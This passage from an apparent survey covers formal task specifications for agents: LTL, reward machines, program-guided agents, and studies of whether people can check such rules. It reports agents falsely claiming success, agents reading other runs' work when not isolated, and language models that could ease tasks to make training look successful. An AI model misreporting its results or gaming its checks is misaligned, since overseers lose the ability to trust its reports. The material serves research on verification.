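An agent that works alone has to decide when it has finished. Lyu and colleagues tested this by asking agents to state whether they had succeeded when they ended an attempt. A hidden checker then examined the simulated objects, and the agents never saw its result. These are the figures for the three best combinations of model and software, with 75 attempts each:

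| Agent | Attempts reported as successes | Of these, actually failures | Failures correctly reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 57 | 3 (5%) | 14 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 in the researchers' software | 49 | 13 (27%) | 14 of 38 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 11 (27%) | 12 of 41 |

More than a quarter of Claude Opus 5's reports of success were false completions. GPT-6 Astra was much more reliable, but it correctly reported only 70% of its failures. In some of the failures missing from the last column, the agent ran out of time or tool calls before it could report anything, so these were not wrong judgements.

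Finishing the commanded motions is poor evidence of success, because an arm can move exactly where the program sends it and still leave a block beside the target. In 122 of the 491 failed attempts across all nine combinations, the robot reached the right place with the object under control but then didn't complete a required step or undid it later.

*Embodied First Exam* can't show how well agents judge their own work, because in most of its tests the agent gets a signal when it succeeds and the test ends. The signal makes the best agent's 34% on the 456 standard tests easier to interpret as a measure of skill, but a robot in someone's kitchen wouldn't get one.

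Outside checks must also be inaccessible to the agent. Bai and colleagues found that agents with command-line access read the work of other development runs when nothing prevented it. The researchers therefore isolated each agent, audited its sessions and hid the final test layouts.

### An exact program for the wrong request

The English version of the river request could mean that the agent should mine gold only if there is a river. A language model that reads it this way will write program A from the previous section, with the gold loop indented under the river condition. The interpreter will carry out this program exactly, so on a map without a river the agent will do nothing, and the trace will show a run that ended normally. The model chose one of the sentence's two readings when it translated the request, but nothing in the code shows that there was a choice.

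The interpreter can't detect this mistake, because it receives only the program. The model could review its own code, but it would probably check it against the same interpretation that produced it. A second model might interpret the sentence differently, which would at least reveal the ambiguity. A programmer can see from the indentation that the gold depends on the river, but may not know whether the speaker intended that.

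The speaker does know, but may not be able to read the program. Watching the agent may not help either, because this program does exactly what the speaker wanted on a map with a river. It could work many times before the agent reaches a map without one. If someone had frozen the program for reuse, it would make the same mistake on every such map.

Practice doesn't reliably catch a misread request. When a gripper misses a plug, the failure is visible whatever the speaker meant, so the agent can correct it by trying again. But a program that follows the wrong reading can pass every practice run if the agent judges those runs by the same reading. Hidden checkers in benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers decided in advance what counts as success, but someone who gives a robot a new request at home usually hasn't written a test for it.

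Some of the translation may not appear in the main program. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, the code contains `parse_obj('the left most block')`. When the program runs, this call sends the English phrase back to the language model, and a second piece of generated code returns the name of a block. Someone reading the main program sees the speaker's words but can't tell which block the robot will take. The Coke can program is easier to check because the original command appears above the code as a comment, so a reader can compare "a bit" with 0.1 and change the number.

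Checking the code against the speaker's intention requires understanding both, but often one person understands the code and another knows the intention. In the river example, the model could ask the speaker, "If there's no river, should I still mine the gold?" The speaker could answer without seeing any code, but the model would first have to detect that the sentence had two readings.

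## Can a formal instruction also govern what the agent learns?

Sun and colleagues trained the Program Guided Agent on 4,000 programs without needing a person to judge its attempts. Each program has one defined meaning, so software could check whether the agent had completed it and give the reward. Software could also generate the practice programs by drawing them at random from the grammar. Both tasks are harder with English. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021) point out in *LTL2Action* that training an agent on English means building a large set of instructions by hand for every environment, with a reward function for each.

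A formal instruction can determine what an agent practises during training and which behaviour earns reward, as well as what the agent does once trained. An instruction used in training doesn't have to list the steps, because the agent can find them as it learns.

### Describing the result instead of the steps

The river program is imperative, meaning it lists what the agent should do and in what order. A declarative instruction describes what has to be true and leaves the agent to work out how to make it true. Much of the research on declarative instructions uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for stating what must happen eventually, always, or before something else.

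LTL formulas combine symbols that are true or false at each time step. For the river task, the symbols could be `river` (there is a river), `bridge` (a bridge stands), `mined` (the agent has just mined gold) and `cleared` (no gold remains). Besides ¬ (not), ∧ (and) and → (if … then), the language has operators for time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F p | p is true at some step, now or later |
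| G p | p is true at every step from now on |
| p U q | q is true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |

The simplest formula for the gold request is `F cleared`. Someone who also wants a bridge before any mining, on maps with a river, could write:

```
(river → (¬mined U bridge)) ∧ F cleared
```

If there is a river at the start, the agent must not mine gold until there is a bridge. On every map, it must eventually leave no gold. The brackets limit the river condition to the first requirement.

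Neither formula mentions wood, so the agent has to discover that a bridge uses up wood, which is harder than following the line `mine(Wood)`. But the formulas avoid two mistakes in the river program. The longer formula doesn't require a second bridge where one already stands, and `F cleared` lets the agent skip the bridge when all the gold is on its side of the river.

LTL can also express a prohibition that lasts for the whole run, such as `G ¬broken`, which means that the agent must never break anything. The grid-world language cannot prohibit damage during a subtask, such as knocking over a vase on the way to the gold.

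### From a formula to a reward

To check a formula, software needs the set of symbols that are true at each step. A labelling function L takes the state s and returns this set. For example, on a map with a river, a bridge and gold, L(s) = {river, bridge} when only the river and bridge symbols are true. The Program Guided Agent's perception module serves a similar purpose.

Standard algorithms can then convert the formula into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For the longer formula, on a map that has gold, the automaton could look like this:

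| Automaton state | When it changes |
|---|---|
| Start | to "bridge needed" if there is a river and no bridge, otherwise to "gold needed" |
| Bridge needed | to "gold needed" when `bridge` becomes true, or to "violated" if `mined` becomes true first |
| Gold needed | to "satisfied" when `cleared` becomes true |
| Satisfied | never |
| Violated | never |

The automaton's state q records the agent's progress, much as the interpreter's position in the program tree does. The policy π(a | s, q) takes both q and the environment's state s as input, so it needs no memory to track whether the agent has built the bridge. The simplest reward is +1 for reaching "satisfied", −1 for reaching "violated" and 0 otherwise.

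A reward machine is a similar automaton with a reward attached to each move. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee for an office. The machine starts in one stage, moves to a second when the agent gets the coffee, and then ends with a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the office. If the agent steps on a decoration at either stage, the episode ends without a reward. Reaching the office without the coffee earns nothing, so the agent's location alone doesn't determine the reward. As with LTL, the policy receives the current stage as part of its input.

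A reward machine can also give partial credit. For the river task, it could give a reward of 0.2 when a bridge stands and 1 when no gold remains, whereas the simple LTL reward gives nothing for the bridge. Software can translate LTL and several other formal languages into reward machines, so people don't have to design each one by hand.

An agent usually receives only rewards, without access to the function that computes them. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the agent that function as a reward machine, which lets it learn more from each step. For example, if the agent reaches the office without coffee, the learning software can calculate the reward for the same step with coffee and train on that case too.

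Reward machines can express sequences, conditions and loops, but their fixed number of stages limits how far they can count. A machine can wait for three pieces of gold, but it can't base the reward on an unlimited count of the agent's visits to a square.

### Practising on random formulas

An agent trained to follow only one formula needs new training for the next. Vaezipoor and colleagues instead gave their agent a new random formula in every training episode. One set of tasks had more than 5 × 10³⁹ possible formulas, so nearly every formula in the tests was new to the agent.

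After every step, software rewrote the formula to leave only what remained to be done. This procedure, called progression, was used instead of an automaton. Once the agent had built a bridge, for example, the longer river formula became `F cleared`. The policy then received the shortened formula and its observation of the environment as input.

On tasks that included things to avoid, agents using one type of network averaged a total reward of 0.89 with progression and 0.32 without it, out of a maximum of 1. This fits Sun and colleagues' results, in which networks did poorly when they had to track their own place in an instruction. A network designed for tree-shaped input reached 0.98 and scored the same on formulas nested up to twice as deeply as those in training.

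Vaezipoor and colleagues wanted the policy to receive all of the remaining instruction, because an agent that sees only the current subtask can make choices that block later ones. They call this approach myopic and cite the Program Guided Agent as an instance. In their example, two rooms each contain a blue square. One room also has a red square and the other a green one, and each door locks behind the agent. An agent told only to reach blue has no basis for choosing a room, so if the next target is equally likely to be red or green, it fails half the time.

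*One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless returned to single subgoals. Its system, GenZ-LTL, uses the automaton to define each subgoal as something to reach and a set of things to avoid. In the "bridge needed" state, the agent has to reach `bridge` and avoid `mined`. A longer formula therefore gives the policy more problems of the same kind.

The system treats avoidance as a hard constraint. With an ordinary penalty, an agent may learn to accept an occasional violation in exchange for finishing sooner. But after a violation, nothing the agent does can satisfy the formula. Guo and colleagues therefore trained a second estimate alongside the usual expected reward:

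V_h(s) = max over future steps t of h(sₜ),

where h is positive in a forbidden state and zero or negative elsewhere. V_h is the worst violation the agent can expect from its current state. Training looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep V_h at or below zero wherever this is possible.

Guo and colleagues also simplified what the agent observes. A simulated robot that moves among coloured zones normally has a set of distance readings for each colour. GenZ-LTL replaces these with one set for the zones to reach and one for the zones to avoid. Reaching blue while avoiding green then becomes the same task for the policy as reaching yellow while avoiding magenta.

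GenZ-LTL was tested on 16 formulas it had not trained on, half in the zone world and half in a grid of letters. The formulas fell into four groups. In each group, GenZ-LTL's average success rate was 95% to 99%, and its average violation rate was no more than 1%. LTL2Action's average success rate on the same groups ranged from 12% to 62%. GenZ-LTL can also give up on a subgoal that takes too long and try another. If it runs out of subgoals, it reports failure, even though a different order might have worked.

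That weakness showed in later tests by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*. They changed the zone world so that all the green zones disappear once the agent enters a purple one. For some formulas, the agent then has to plan several steps ahead. The table shows average success on eight formulas:

| System | Five ordinary formulas | Three that need planning ahead |
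|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 59% | 33% |
| GenZ-LTL | 96% | 55% |
| StructLTL | 96% | 93% |

StructLTL, built by Jackermeier and colleagues, searches the automaton for routes to success and writes each route as a sequence of conditions to reach and avoid. It uses a learned estimate to select the route most likely to work, and selects a route again whenever the automaton changes state. The policy takes the whole route as input and gives most of the weight to the current step. When GenZ-LTL succeeded in this world, it usually finished faster than StructLTL, which Jackermeier and colleagues attribute to GenZ-LTL's simplified observations. A version of GenZ-LTL without them took longer than StructLTL on all eight formulas.

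StructLTL trained on random sequences of at most two steps, with a reward of +1 for completing a sequence and −1 for reaching something it should avoid. It then outperformed the other systems on formulas with up to 12 nested steps. Jackermeier and colleagues also tested the agent in a simulated warehouse, where it moves crates and vases. They trained it on combinations of at most two conditions and tested it on combinations of three, such as holding a vase and a crate in a particular region. It succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task.

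These results show that agents can follow new combinations of familiar symbols. None of the tests required StructLTL or GenZ-LTL to understand a new symbol. The formulas also quickly become difficult for people. One warehouse task, to carry a crate to region B without putting it down on the way, looks like this:

```
(crate → (crate U region_b)) U
  (crate ∧ region_b ∧ (region_b U (¬crate ∧ region_b)))
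```

StructLTL succeeded at this task in 95% of runs, but most people would struggle to check that the formula matches the English.

### When the labels are wrong

All three systems assume that the labelling function is correct. This is easy to ensure in a simulator, which records every object's position. Jackermeier and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as a limitation and suggest learning the labelling function from camera images or using pretrained models to detect events.

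A wrong label does more damage in training than in a single run. If the labelling function outputs `cleared` while a piece of gold is hidden behind a tree, the automaton moves to "satisfied" and the agent receives a reward of +1. The task is wrongly marked complete, and the reward also reinforces whatever the agent just did. With enough training, an agent could learn to prefer situations in which the labelling function makes mistakes.

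*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem, in which the software must also learn the reward machine from the agent's experience. Detection errors can then produce a machine that describes the wrong task. The paper's method, Prob-IRM, uses probabilities instead of definite labels. It searches for a simple machine that fits the recorded runs, giving more weight to runs with less uncertainty, and learns a new one when a run no longer seems to fit. The agent also tracks how likely it is to be in each stage of the task.

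Agents trained this way performed about as well as agents with handmade reward machines, despite the noisy labels. The method handles uncertainty about whether an event happened, but it can't correct a symbol that poorly matches what someone wanted, such as `cleared` when they cared only about the gold near the house.

### One program for control, checking and learning

Wang and colleagues built SUN, a system that tests a robot program in simulation and freezes it before policy training begins. They used a second definition of success to check the first. Each program consists of relations between objects, such as a gripper reaching a handle or staying aligned with it. A language model builds these relations from ten operations, including moving in a direction, rotating, and holding an object.

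Software compiles every relation into three forms. The control objective tells a planning controller what to minimise, the completion test determines whether the robot has met the condition, and the learning cost measures how far a policy in training still has to go. For a gripper that has to reach a point, let d be its distance from the point in metres. With a tolerance of one centimetre, the three forms are:

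| Form | Formula | d = 0.5 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control objective | ½d² | 0.125 | 0.005 | about 0.00001 |
| Completion test | d ≤ 0.01 | no | no | yes |
| Learning cost | d² / (d² + 0.25) | 0.5 | about 0.04 | about 0.0001 |

The three formulas differ because they have different uses. For instance, the learning cost stays below 1 so that a distant target can't produce a very large penalty. But all three refer to the same gripper and the same point. If a person wrote them separately, the controller could move the gripper to one side of a handle while the reward was higher on the other.

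If the planning controller can't carry out the program in simulation, the language model receives a report of which condition failed and by how much, then repairs the earliest failure. In 45 attempts, five for each of nine tasks, 29 programs passed without repair, and repair raised the total to 43. The most common errors were reversing a direction and confusing parallel with perpendicular. A 15-stage program for stacking three cubes passed every time without repair, so length was not the main difficulty.

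This testing is cheap compared with learning. Writing and checking the programs took 1.55 of the 122.67 GPU-hours that the nine tasks needed.

The independent success check matters when a program's own tests are wrong. Suppose the last stage of a drawer program measured only how far the gripper had moved. If the gripper slipped off the handle and moved backwards without the drawer, the program would report success, but the independent check, which measures the drawer, would not.

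The trials in simulation catch some of these false completions, but a policy tries many more movements than they cover, so it could still find one during training. The reward therefore includes a penalty for false completions, along with a progress score for each stage:

S = 1 − (Σ wⱼcⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ),

where cⱼ is the learning cost of condition j and wⱼ is its weight. If a stage has two equally weighted conditions with costs of 0.5 and 0.1, its score is 0.7. The reward at each step is

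r = λ₁[S − S_best]₊ + λ₂·stage + λ₃·success − λ₄·false − λ₅‖u‖².

S_best is the highest score so far in the current stage, and the + means a drop counts as zero. The agent earns progress reward only by beating that score, so it can't collect more by moving back and forth. The next three terms reward completing a stage, reward passing the independent check and penalise a false completion. The last term discourages large action values u, and each λ scales its term.

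### How much the program contributes

The planning controller succeeded in 83.76% of trials, but it is slow because it plans during every movement. Wang and colleagues used its successful trials to train a network to imitate it. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one to make small corrections to its actions. Together, the networks succeeded in an average of 82.03% of trials in the main experiment and 79.43% over three runs of the whole process.

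They also tested versions with parts missing:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone, with the program's reward | 0% |
| Imitation, without being told the current stage | 9.44% |
| Imitation, with the current stage | 24.75% |
| Imitation with the stage, then corrections learned from a sparse reward | 35.67% |
| Imitation with the stage, then corrections learned from the program's reward | 82.03% |

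The program's reward did not help agents trained from scratch. These agents got stuck in the early stages, often keeping the gripper at the right angle while moving it away from the target. But when the network could already imitate the controller, the program's reward more than doubled success compared with a sparse reward. Wang and colleagues don't report a version with only the false-completion penalty removed, so the penalty's own contribution is unknown.

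The finished controllers can then make recordings for training camera-based policies. They generated 246.79 minutes of successful movement per hour of production, 10.57 times the 23.34 minutes that people produced by controlling the simulated robot by hand. The controllers can exceed 60 minutes per hour because they run in simulation. Their rate excludes the time needed to train them, and with that time included, the system overtook a person after an average of 513 successful recordings.

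The controllers' recordings were also better for training than those from four other automatic methods. With 500 recordings per task, camera-based policies trained on them averaged 46.02% in simulation, compared with 22.44% for the best alternative. On physical robots, policies trained on the controllers' recordings succeeded in 34.0% of 106 trials across six tasks, so seeing and handling real objects evidently remains difficult even when the task is precisely defined.

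### What freezing prevents

Once a program passes its trials, the language model is still allowed to change each condition's weight in the reward and the size limit on the learned corrections, but not the conditions themselves, their tolerances or the order of the stages. Otherwise, it might make training look more successful by making the task easier, for example by treating a drawer as open after five centimetres instead of twenty.

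The tolerances matter as much as the wording. Wang and colleagues' current software can set looser tolerances for learning than for the controller's trials, up to five centimetres instead of two, but they used the same tolerances for both in the experiments they report.

Wang and colleagues compared their system with Eureka, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the reward function and keeps the versions that work best. Eureka averaged 12.85% on the nine tasks while using almost four times as much computing. Its controllers also did worse in the final evaluation than in training, which Wang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the rewards fit the training runs too closely.

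This doesn't show that freezing caused the difference. Eureka had no controller to imitate, and the frozen program's reward produced no successes without imitation. A fairer test would give both systems the same starting network and let only one rewrite the task.

### When the frozen definition is wrong

Freezing also preserves mistakes. If an instruction includes a requirement that none of the ten operations can express, the language model records it as unsupported and leaves it out of the program. For example, someone might ask for a drawer to be opened without waking the baby. A success check that measures only how far the drawer has moved would accept a program that ignores noise, and nothing in training would then teach the policy to be quiet. To catch the omission in time, someone has to read the record before training starts.

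A misread sentence is harder to find than an omitted one because nothing is missing from the formula. A language model that makes the gold depend on the river, as in program A, would write `river → F cleared`. On a map without a river, this formula is true from the first step, so the agent receives +1 before it moves. The training record would show perfect success on those maps. An independent check might also miss the mistake, because Wang and colleagues' system derives both the check and the program from the same instruction.

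Guo and colleagues warn that poorly constructed specifications can lead to unsafe behaviour, because the agent's behaviour depends so closely on them. How easily someone can correct the mistake depends on how the agent was trained. StructLTL's policy was trained on many formulas, so a person could replace the faulty one with `F cleared` and run the agent again immediately. A SUN controller is trained for one program, so correcting that program means repeating the trials and the training, then making new recordings for any camera-based policy that learned from the old ones.

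## Can people read, check and correct these programs?

In Program A, the agent mined gold only if there was a river. Anyone who notices this mistake can fix it by moving the gold loop out of the `if`. Transparent programs are supposed to let people read them and correct their mistakes in this way. Researchers have assumed this far more often than they have tested it, and the few experiments with people give conflicting results.

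### Editing programs that a search found

The most encouraging result comes from *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies* (Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Its system, LEAPS, produces programs that serve as the agent's policy, working from reward alone, without demonstrations or a written request. The agent, Karel, operates in a grid with walls, where it can move forward, turn left or right, and pick up or put down markers.

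Changing one word can ruin a working program, so building programs word by word through trial and error is very inefficient. LEAPS therefore begins by learning a kind of map on which similar programs are close together. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 of them for training. One network converts a program into a point on the map, which is a list of 256 numbers, and another converts the point back into a program. Training rewards the pair of networks when the rebuilt program behaves like the original:

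R = (1/N) Σₜ 1[the first t actions of both programs are the same],

where t runs from 1 to N, the length of the longer run. If two four-step programs differ only at the last step, R is 3/4. This helps to place `repeat(2): move()` near `move() move()`, which looks different but does the same thing. A third network learns to predict a program's actions from its point, which also pulls similar behaviour together.

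For a new task, LEAPS picks a batch of points, converts them into programs, runs the programs and records their rewards. It then picks the next batch from around the best points and repeats. On the task of climbing a staircase to a marker, one search ended with this program (the function names here are slightly simplified):

```
while not markers_present():
    turn_right()
    move()
while right_is_clear():
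    turn_left()
    move()
```

Trivedi and colleagues argue that people can trust such programs more because "one can simply read and interpret them." Each line of this program is easy to read, but the whole is harder to understand. On open ground, repeatedly turning right and stepping forward would move the agent in a small square. How these steps get it up a staircase depends on what happens when it walks into a wall, which the program doesn't state.

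To test whether people could work with such programs, Trivedi and colleagues chose three tasks that LEAPS had not fully solved. TopOff rewards adding markers to squares that already have them, FourCorner involves the four corners of the grid, and Harvester requires picking up a marker from every square. Participants had half an hour per program to learn the language, work out what the program did and improve it. They could change up to five statements, and then tried again from the original with a limit of three. The table shows the average reward, where 1 is the maximum:

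| Task | Original program | Three edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopOff | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| FourCorner | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Harvester | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The average improvement was 97.1% with three edits and 125% with five. Much of this comes from FourCorner, where the original reward was so low that the percentage gains were 200% and 268%. The other two tasks improved by an average of about 46% with three edits and 53% with five.

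Only three people took part, and Trivedi and colleagues don't explain how they chose them. They describe the participants as non-experts, but all three had programming experience and were new only to this language and these tasks. The three-edit attempts also came second, so participants had already practised on the same program.

The example edits show what kind of understanding the task required. The original FourCorner program turned the agent to the right more than two dozen times and put down a single marker. One participant left nearly all the pointless turns in place and used three edits to create this near the end:

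```
repeat(4):
    repeat(9):
        move()
    put_marker()
    turn_right()
```

This raised the reward from 0.25 to 1.0. The participant had to understand the language and the task, but hardly needed to understand the old program. The new loop also works for only one grid size. On a larger grid, nine steps would leave the markers short of the corners. A loop that moved the agent until it met a wall would work at any size.

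The screen showed participants the agent moving under the current program, along with the program's reward, the original reward and the best reward so far, so they could try a change and see at once whether it worked. The experiment therefore shows that programmers can quickly improve a short program when they get immediate feedback on its performance, but not whether they could have found the faults by reading it.

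### Judging rules before the agent runs

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people only a set of rules and asked them whether an agent that followed the rules would always succeed. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numbers and time limits. For example, the formula G₍₀,₁₀₎(speed < 2) means that the speed must stay below 2 from time 0 to time 10.

The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. For each case, participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules for blue's movements, and chose one of three answers:

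- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because blue can follow them and still lose.

A simple example, which is not from the experiment, shows why this is hard. Suppose the agent should fetch a flag and bring it home, and the rule is `F flag ∧ F home`, meaning that the agent must be at the flag at some point and at home at some point. If the agent starts at home, it has already met the second half, so it can walk to the flag and stay there. Someone who pictures the agent going to the flag and returning will miss this mistake, because that plan also satisfies the rule. The correct rule is `F (flag ∧ F home)`, which requires the agent to be at home after reaching the flag.

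Sixty-two adults took part. Some were volunteers from the general public, and others came from research groups that work on formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. They learned the rules of the game and the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned extra money for each correct answer.

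On average, participants were right in 13.6 of the 30 cases, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored about 33%, but approving every rule set would have scored about 50%, because half of them were valid.

Participants approved valid rules more often than they rejected them, and they showed an even stronger tendency to wrongly approve rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the rules allowed. This is a bad pattern for a safety check, because people are most likely to approve the rules that most need rejecting.

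Each rule set appeared as a raw formula, as an English translation with one condition per line and indentation to show the structure, or as a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the English version, but the format had no detectable effect on how often they were right. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't explain most of the errors. The difficulty seems to be working out what the rules allow, which doesn't depend on the notation.

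Longer and more deeply nested rules did not produce significantly more errors either, although errors did trend slightly upward. All the rules were short, at 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues note that all but the simplest robot behaviours would need longer ones.

People who knew more about formal methods scored only somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28), and their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who rated themselves as familiar with the field were very confident, and about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The other 49 were only slightly more confident when they were right, so a supervisor couldn't use either group's confidence to decide which approvals to check again.

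Siu and colleagues don't claim that real operators would be right only 45% of the time. The participants were new to the task, while an operator would know the system and have some idea of how often its rules were faulty. A wrong answer also cost participants only a small bonus, and people might read more carefully if a mistake could injure someone or get the reader fired.

They also searched for papers published from 2012 to 2022 on temporal logic and interpretability, explainability or transparency, to see how other researchers had supported the claim that formal rules are interpretable. Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social-science research to support their approach. None of the 25 included a test in which anyone other than the authors interpreted the specifications it produced.

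### Mistakes about what formulas mean

Some errors come from misunderstanding the language itself. One study began with a research talk about using LTL to plan robot movements. Two people noticed a mistake in the speaker's short introduction to LTL, but the speaker and the rest of the audience, some of whom knew LTL, missed it. The two then studied how common such mistakes were.

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, gave short problems to students in a university logic course and to researchers who had used LTL before. Some problems asked them to explain a formula in English, and others asked them to write a formula for an English sentence. The table shows the share of wrong answers:

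| Group | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, written survey | 23% | 47% |
| Researchers, written survey | 15% | 28% |
| Students, explaining their reasoning aloud | 24% | 47% |

People did better at reading formulas than at writing them, which helps anyone who only has to check one. But experienced researchers still misread roughly one in seven, even though these formulas were about a panel of three lights or a toy locomotive and were far shorter than the crate-carrying formula from the warehouse tests.

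Many of the errors followed patterns. For example, many people thought `p U q` (p until q) allowed p to stay true forever without q ever happening. Half of the students in the written survey made this mistake when translating formulas into English.

The misreading would matter for the longer river formula, `(river → (¬mined U bridge)) ∧ F cleared`. If a map has a river but no gold to mine, the formula still requires the agent to build a bridge. A reader who thinks the bridge is optional would expect the agent to be finished immediately.

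People also left out "always", or read F as if it meant "the first time". Asked to write that a red light is on in exactly one state, some answered

```
F (red ∧ X G ¬red)
```

where X means "at the next step". This requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off. But the light could have gone on and off several times before that moment. Seventeen people made this error, including two formal-methods researchers.

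English keywords can also cause mistakes. In one version of the course, students used a language that writes X as `after`. Some wrote `red after (not red)`, apparently meaning that the light is on and then goes off, as the word suggests in English. The language treated the space before `after` as "and". In one student's description of a light that keeps going off and on, this produced a formula that required the light to be on and off at the same moment. The software raised no error because the answer was grammatically valid. The board that oversees Alloy, the modelling tool behind the language, has since agreed that a space within a line will no longer count as "and".

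Greenman and colleagues also asked participants whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and found that these participants were right more often than those in the capture-the-flag experiment. That is partly because they had two possible answers instead of three and had studied LTL. But they showed a similar bias. They had more trouble recognising that a sequence violated a formula than that it satisfied one.

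### Why editing went better than judging

To improve a program's score, an editor has to find one change that works, and little is lost when an attempt fails. But before approving a set of rules, a reviewer has to rule out every way of following them that leads to a bad outcome. A single run isn't enough for this because it shows only one of the behaviors the rules allow.

The on-screen reward also gave Trivedi and colleagues' participants a correct definition of success. People often don't have one, and without it they would see no reason to edit program A after watching it run on a map with a river.

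The type of language probably matters too. A reader can trace the river program through a particular map line by line, but a temporal formula doesn't specify the steps, so checking it means imagining behaviour that nobody intended. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiment seem to have found this hardest.

These explanations are plausible, but the studies can't distinguish between them. One had 3 programmers and the other had 62 people with very different backgrounds, and the studies measured different things. A better test would give the same people both kinds of instruction, with and without a running score.

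A person who approves a language model's program before a robot runs it is more like Siu and colleagues' participants. They have to judge the program in advance, usually without a reward to guide them, and they may be inclined to approve it. They may also be unable to program. None of these experiments asked people to check code that a language model had written from their own request, so the results apply to that case only by analogy.

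### Scoring readability without readers

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have looked for measurements that a computer can make instead. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, use one language model as a reader and another to test what the reader understood. The first model receives a program and explains it in ordinary English, without programming terms or a line-by-line description. The second receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the program. If the rebuilt program behaves like the original, the original was probably easy to explain. In symbols, the score for a set of n programs is

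LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, π′),

where π is an original program, π′ is the rebuilt one and B measures how similarly they behave, from 0 to 1. The second model gets five attempts at each program, and only the best one counts. A third model checks the explanation for programming terms, since the first could otherwise just dictate the code.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs that they had reason to think were hard to read. Ten ordinary programs for tasks such as sorting a list all scored 1.0. Versions of the same programs from a contest for deliberately unreadable code all scored 0. They also took programs that play a strategy game and padded them with lines that do nothing. The table shows how often the rebuilt program chose the same action as the original:

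| Programs | No padding | Some padding | More padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 found by a search | 94.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| 10 written by people | 98% | 92% | 85% |

For comparison, a different program picked at random from the 20 agreed with the original 73.3% of the time. So with the most padding, the explanation was no better for reproducing those programs' actions than a randomly picked program.

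The score falls when programs get more confusing, as it should. But no people read the programs, so the experiment doesn't show that the score matches human understanding. Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4, which may have more knowledge of strategy games than a beginner, and less knowledge of an unusual programming language than the person who designed it. They regard studies with people as the gold standard, and they warn against training a system to maximise the score, because the models might then find ways to pass on the program without explaining it.

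Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measured a narrower property, simulatability, which is how easily a person could work through a policy by hand. This can mean how much work it takes to find the action for a single situation, which they estimated from the time a computer needs to do the same, or how much there is to read in the whole policy, which they estimated from its size in bytes.

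A program that is quick to apply can still take a long time to read. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines which question comes next. A full tree ten questions deep contains 1,023 questions, but choosing an action uses only ten of them. A small neural network may be quicker to read but slower to apply, because choosing each action uses all of its arithmetic.

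Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 simple policies to imitate neural networks that already performed well in games and simulated control tasks. The policies included decision trees, weighted sums and very small networks. Before measuring them, they rewrote each one as plain Python with every calculation spelled out. Otherwise, one short command could contain thousands of multiplications, and policies of very different sizes would look equally simple.

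Trees were easier to simulate than networks when measured by time, but a network could be easier than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. No type of policy gave the best balance of simplicity and performance on every task. A small network did best at landing a simulated spacecraft, and a tree did best at the video game Pong. In Seaquest, a game in which the agent observes 180 numbers at each step, none of the simple policies reached the target score.

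A policy is therefore not necessarily easy for people to follow just because it is a program or a tree. However, these measurements only apply to policies without loops. The written-out length of a loop changes with the situation, so Kohler and colleagues would need to extend their method to score something like the river program. Computer time and file size also can't show whether the conditions in a policy mean anything to the reader.

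A policy in *DiPRL* illustrates the gap between calculating an action and understanding a policy. The program balances a pole on a moving cart and achieves the maximum score:

```
if -0.16 - 0.31*f0 - 2.1*f1 - 6.6*f2 - 2.3*f3 > 0:
    left
else:
    right
```

Here f0 and f1 are the cart's position and speed, and f2 and f3 are the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. If f2 is 0.1 and the others are 0, the sum is −0.82, so the program pushes right. Anyone with a calculator can work out which way the program will push in any situation, but few people could tell from the five numbers that the pole will stay up, or notice if one of them were wrong.

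This system's developers warn that readable syntax could lead people to trust a policy too much when nobody has tested its behaviour. They left studies with people to future work.

### Asking about behaviour instead of formulas

If people find it hard to judge formulas, software can give them an easier task. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several sets of rules and asking which is valid, since people who have to choose can't just approve what they see. They also suggest showing examples of what the rules allow, and training people to look for violations, as auditors are trained to do.

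*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes software that learns a formula without ever asking the user to read one. The software keeps a list of all the formulas, up to a certain size, that agree with the user's answers so far. It picks two and searches for a sequence of events that one allows and the other forbids. The user says whether that sequence would be acceptable, and the software removes every formula that disagrees with the answer.

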